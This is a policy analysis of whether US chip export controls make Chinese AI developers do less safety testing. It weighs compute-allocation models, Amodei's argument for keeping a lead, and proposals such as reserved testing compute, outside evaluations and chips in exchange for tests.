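If a developer doubles its compute for both safety and performance, s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and the developer starts with 9 to 1 odds of avoiding disaster, a 90% chance. If θ is 0.5, doubling its compute improves the odds to 10.7 to 1. If θ is 2, the odds fall to 6.4 to 1, or 86%, even though the developer has doubled its safety work. Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical competitors, more expensive compute raises safety only when θ is greater than α/β. They also note that researchers have studied how safety grows with compute far less than how performance does, so nobody can say with confidence which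 case applies.

Export controls make compute scarcer for one side only. In the model, a small discount for a single competitor lowers overall safety unless θ is low. A discount large enough to stop rivals from competing raises safety, because the favoured developer can then be more careful. Easing the controls would act as a modest discount for the side that is behind. When θ is high, bringing competitors closer together makes both cut corners on safety, which is a serious theoretical argument against easing. The exception in the model is a competitor that is much more worried about safety than its rivals, and nothing in the testing record suggests that Chinese developers are.

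*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, reviews similar models. In one, dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In another, two firms find it harder to slow down when they can hide what their AI systems can do. All these models leave out a good deal, including that Chinese developers compete for customers as well as for first place, and that several give their weights away.

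### Arguments for easing the controls

The people Graylin met in Shanghai made the most direct argument, that constrained laboratories cut corners, though they gave no examples and wanted the controls lifted. Under the allocation model, they could be right only if safety compute falls faster than the budget, or if the safety work uses so much compute that doubling its cost matters. The long searches used in adversarial training and the monitoring of a popular service fit the second condition much better than tests do.

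Graylin judges that the controls still impose real burdens, but that tightening them further achieves less now that Chinese companies have adapted to the shortage, and that it damages trust. The two governments would need some trust to agree on safety tests. His contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its word. *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's version of a report in China's Global Times, quotes the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang calling it contradictory to seek Chinese cooperation on slowing AI while trying to widen the American lead.

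Nvidia argues that every chip it can't sell in China creates demand for Huawei. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that this was probably correct over 10 to 15 years. He thought it hardly mattered, because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. Much of the disagreement over the controls is about how long they need to remain effective.

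### Arguments against easing them

A government that supplies chips for safety work can't easily stop a company from using them for something else, because compute is interchangeable. According to Gan, Anthropic described its compute in a filing as "a single, fungible pool". *Silent Saboteurs*, an early 2025 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, predicted that leading developers outside China would use DeepSeek's efficiency gains to build bigger models instead of cutting their budgets. Chinese developers have even more reason to build bigger models with new chips, since China "meaningfully lags only on compute", according to Chhabra's (2025) testimony to the US Senate.

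Safety work could still grow with more chips. The developer that always uses 10% of its compute for safety would put 10 of every 100 new units there. The other 90 would go to capability, however, and whether the resulting model would be safer depends on θ, which is unknown.

Slower progress also means fewer dangerous abilities to test for. *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026) reports a July 2026 letter in which Amodei wrote that China couldn't build models more powerful than American ones without American chips. A model that can't plan a cyberattack is less dangerous whether or not anyone has tested it. But Amodei also wrote that distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would normally allow. The controls were already in force when GLM-5.2 came within about four months of an American model on narrow hacking tasks, so they have not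 kept dangerous abilities out of Chinese models for long.

Longer gaps between releases could give testers more time. If Moonshot's interval grew from six months to twelve, the same staff would have twice as long for each full round of testing. But in November, when its flagship was late, Zhipu filled the gap with a smaller model that would also need testing, which suggests that this gain may not last. A company that doesn't want to test will also use extra time for something else, much as it would extra compute.

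### Amodei's lead and Qian's reply

Amodei's main argument concerns safety work in the United States. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were level, neither would have much reason to slow down, and American opponents of regulation would be right that it would let China jump ahead. With a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months making its models safe and still be in front. Companies in democracies could do this together because the same law can bind them all, whereas no law binds both Washington and Beijing. Export controls widen the lead without requiring American companies to go faster. Amodei admitted that the plan might be futile.

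*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an earlier race model with a similar result, in which the risk of disaster depends on the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Anthropic's case for tighter controls likewise contrasts a commanding lead for democracies in 2028 with a nearly even race. But Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from the controls whether or not they made AI safer. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

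By September 2026 Amodei wanted to start using the lead to make time for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His plan begins with placing outside evaluators in each company, with access like an employee's, so that others can check whether the company is keeping its promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added proposals for legislation in November, including limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping the export controls.

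When people in Washington told Qian that a bigger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down, she asked how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She infers from American policy that the answer is always "larger". Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up. They point to its electricity supply, engineers or data, but Qian argues that none of these makes up for the shortage of chips. If Americans decide how large a lead they need based on fear rather than measurement, "get ahead first" will always be a reason not to slow down.

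Qian doesn't dispute that a lead creates room to be careful, but she doubts that anyone will use it. Her doubt has some support in the numbers. In Amodei's example, the United States uses a quarter of its lead for safety. American government testers put GLM-5.2 about six months behind, so a quarter of the lead would be about six weeks. Supporters of the controls could answer her by saying in advance how large a lead would make American companies slow down, and by how much.

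Amodei's argument and the compute-scarcity explanation can both be true. The controls might lead Chinese developers to do less safety testing and still make AI safer overall, if American laboratories used the time well. If those laboratories didn't slow down, the safety case for the controls would depend entirely on their effect on Chinese models.

### Compute reserved for testing

Several people have proposed that AI developers in general set compute aside for safety. Gan lists a proposal by the AI Futures Project to set minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, and a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and others to spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured to a single alignment programme over four years. For Chinese developers, the equivalent would be compute reserved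 for safety but controlled by an outside organisation, such as a Chinese testing institute or a foreign cloud company.

A reserve would work only if scarce compute is what stops the testing. Even then, some of it would in effect go to capability. If the developer that has 100 units and always spends 10% on safety received 5 more for safety only, it would want to spend 10.5 units on safety. It would use the 5 reserved units and 5.5 of its own, and move the other 4.5 it had been spending on safety to capability, so nine-tenths of the gift would add to capability without breaking any rule. With the same 5 units, the developer with 50 units and m = 5, which had cut safety to 0.5, would raise its safety compute to 5 and its capability compute by only 0.5. A reserve therefore adds most where testing has almost stopped. But if testing stopped because managers didn't care about it, the reserved chips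 might sit idle.

The compute set aside for safety tests could be small. The 24 rounds of hacking tests used 42,600 GPU-hours, or about 60 accelerators running for a month. The remote-access rule probably lets Chinese developers rent that many without a licence, which is a strong reason to doubt that the controls prevent these tests.

Checking for diversion is easier with rented chips. Gan cites research showing that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, so they could forbid training on the reserved machines. That rule would not stop a developer from using the machines to serve customers or generate training data, which, like testing, are mostly inference. To limit those uses, the cloud company could cut the machines off from the internet and compare the hours used with the tests the developer reports.

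### Outside tests of open models

Graylin found unprompted support in Shanghai for an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. One proposal at a session at the conference was for countries to recognise one another's tests and share test suites without adopting common laws. Graylin supports a jointly recognised set of tests and compares it with the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while they were adversaries.

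Outside testers bring both compute and know-how, so they can help even when it is unclear which of the two a developer lacks. But a developer can ignore a bad result unless customers or regulators react. Testing also has to happen before the weights are public, as it did with Kimi K3, and delaying release by a few weeks to allow it could become normal practice.

The testers use their own chips, so the developer has none to divert. The test questions could leak and a developer could train its model on them, so shared test suites would need a private portion that changes regularly. Graylin reports that critics of such a deal also worry that a joint standard would make Chinese rules on political content seem more respectable. Limiting the standard to hacking, biological and chemical risks would reduce that problem, and he thinks Chinese officials would accept those subjects more readily than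 loss of control.

### Safety methods that need little compute

Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's published safety methods. Concordia AI already does something similar in Beijing. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, says in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Chinese AI* that Concordia works directly with leading Chinese companies on safety frameworks. Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models, and Concordia staff contributed to a companion report that evaluated more than 20 models in seven areas of risk.

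Safety methods that need less compute would help developers that lack either compute or know-how. In the allocation model, the developer with 50 units dropped a 2-unit test that it valued at 3, because using those units for the test would have reduced the value of its capability work by 3.7. If a better method needs only half a unit, that loss falls to 0.9 and the developer runs the test again. Quadrupling its chips would also have led it to run the test, but would have given it 150 more units for capability work. Weak incentives are a smaller obstacle to this measure than to the others, since a company that cares only a little about safety may still adopt a method that needs very little compute.

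Publishing a safety method gives an importer no chips to divert. It can free some compute for capability work, but only as much as the developer was already using for safety. The more serious risk is that, as Gan notes, legitimate safety research can also make models more capable. Publishers would therefore have to choose what to release, and classifiers and test designs are probably safer to release than new training techniques. Outside tests would show whether developers had adopted the methods.

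### Chips in exchange for tests

Graylin suggests a conditional trial in which Washington removes a few non-sensitive companies from its restricted lists and can put them back. Making chip access depend on safety tests would go further, but it has a partial precedent. According to Rhodium Group, the AI Diffusion Rule would have given data-centre operators easier access to chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

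Offering chips in exchange for testing is meant to address weak incentives. It could work even if the chip shortage didn't cause the lack of testing, but only if developers badly want American chips. Developers that lack know-how may produce impressive paperwork but poor tests. Beijing would also have to let them accept the offer. It discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington allowed them again, which the podcast's host took as a sign that China isn't putting the AI race above everything else. Beijing could equally have been protecting Chinese chipmakers. Rented chips abroad may be a better offer, since Alibaba and ByteDance applied for more than a million H200s for their data centres in South-East Asia.

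Renting also makes enforcement easier. Amodei pointed out to ChinaTalk that a supplier can cut off cloud access at once, whereas a buyer keeps its chips and can train one model after another. A cloud customer would still keep any model it had already trained. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the required tests on the finished model, and the cloud company could report how many GPU-hours the customer had used for training.

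The main difficulty is that an offer of chips large enough to change a developer's behaviour would mostly provide compute for capability, and Jensen and colleagues give reasons to think that modest help for a trailing competitor can make everyone less safe. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a model of the AI supply chain, audits and fines raise safety spending without costing the regulator anything, although they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, but someone has to pay for them. Washington can't fine Zhipu for skipping a safety test, but China's internet regulator could make the test a condition of registration without anyone supplying chips.
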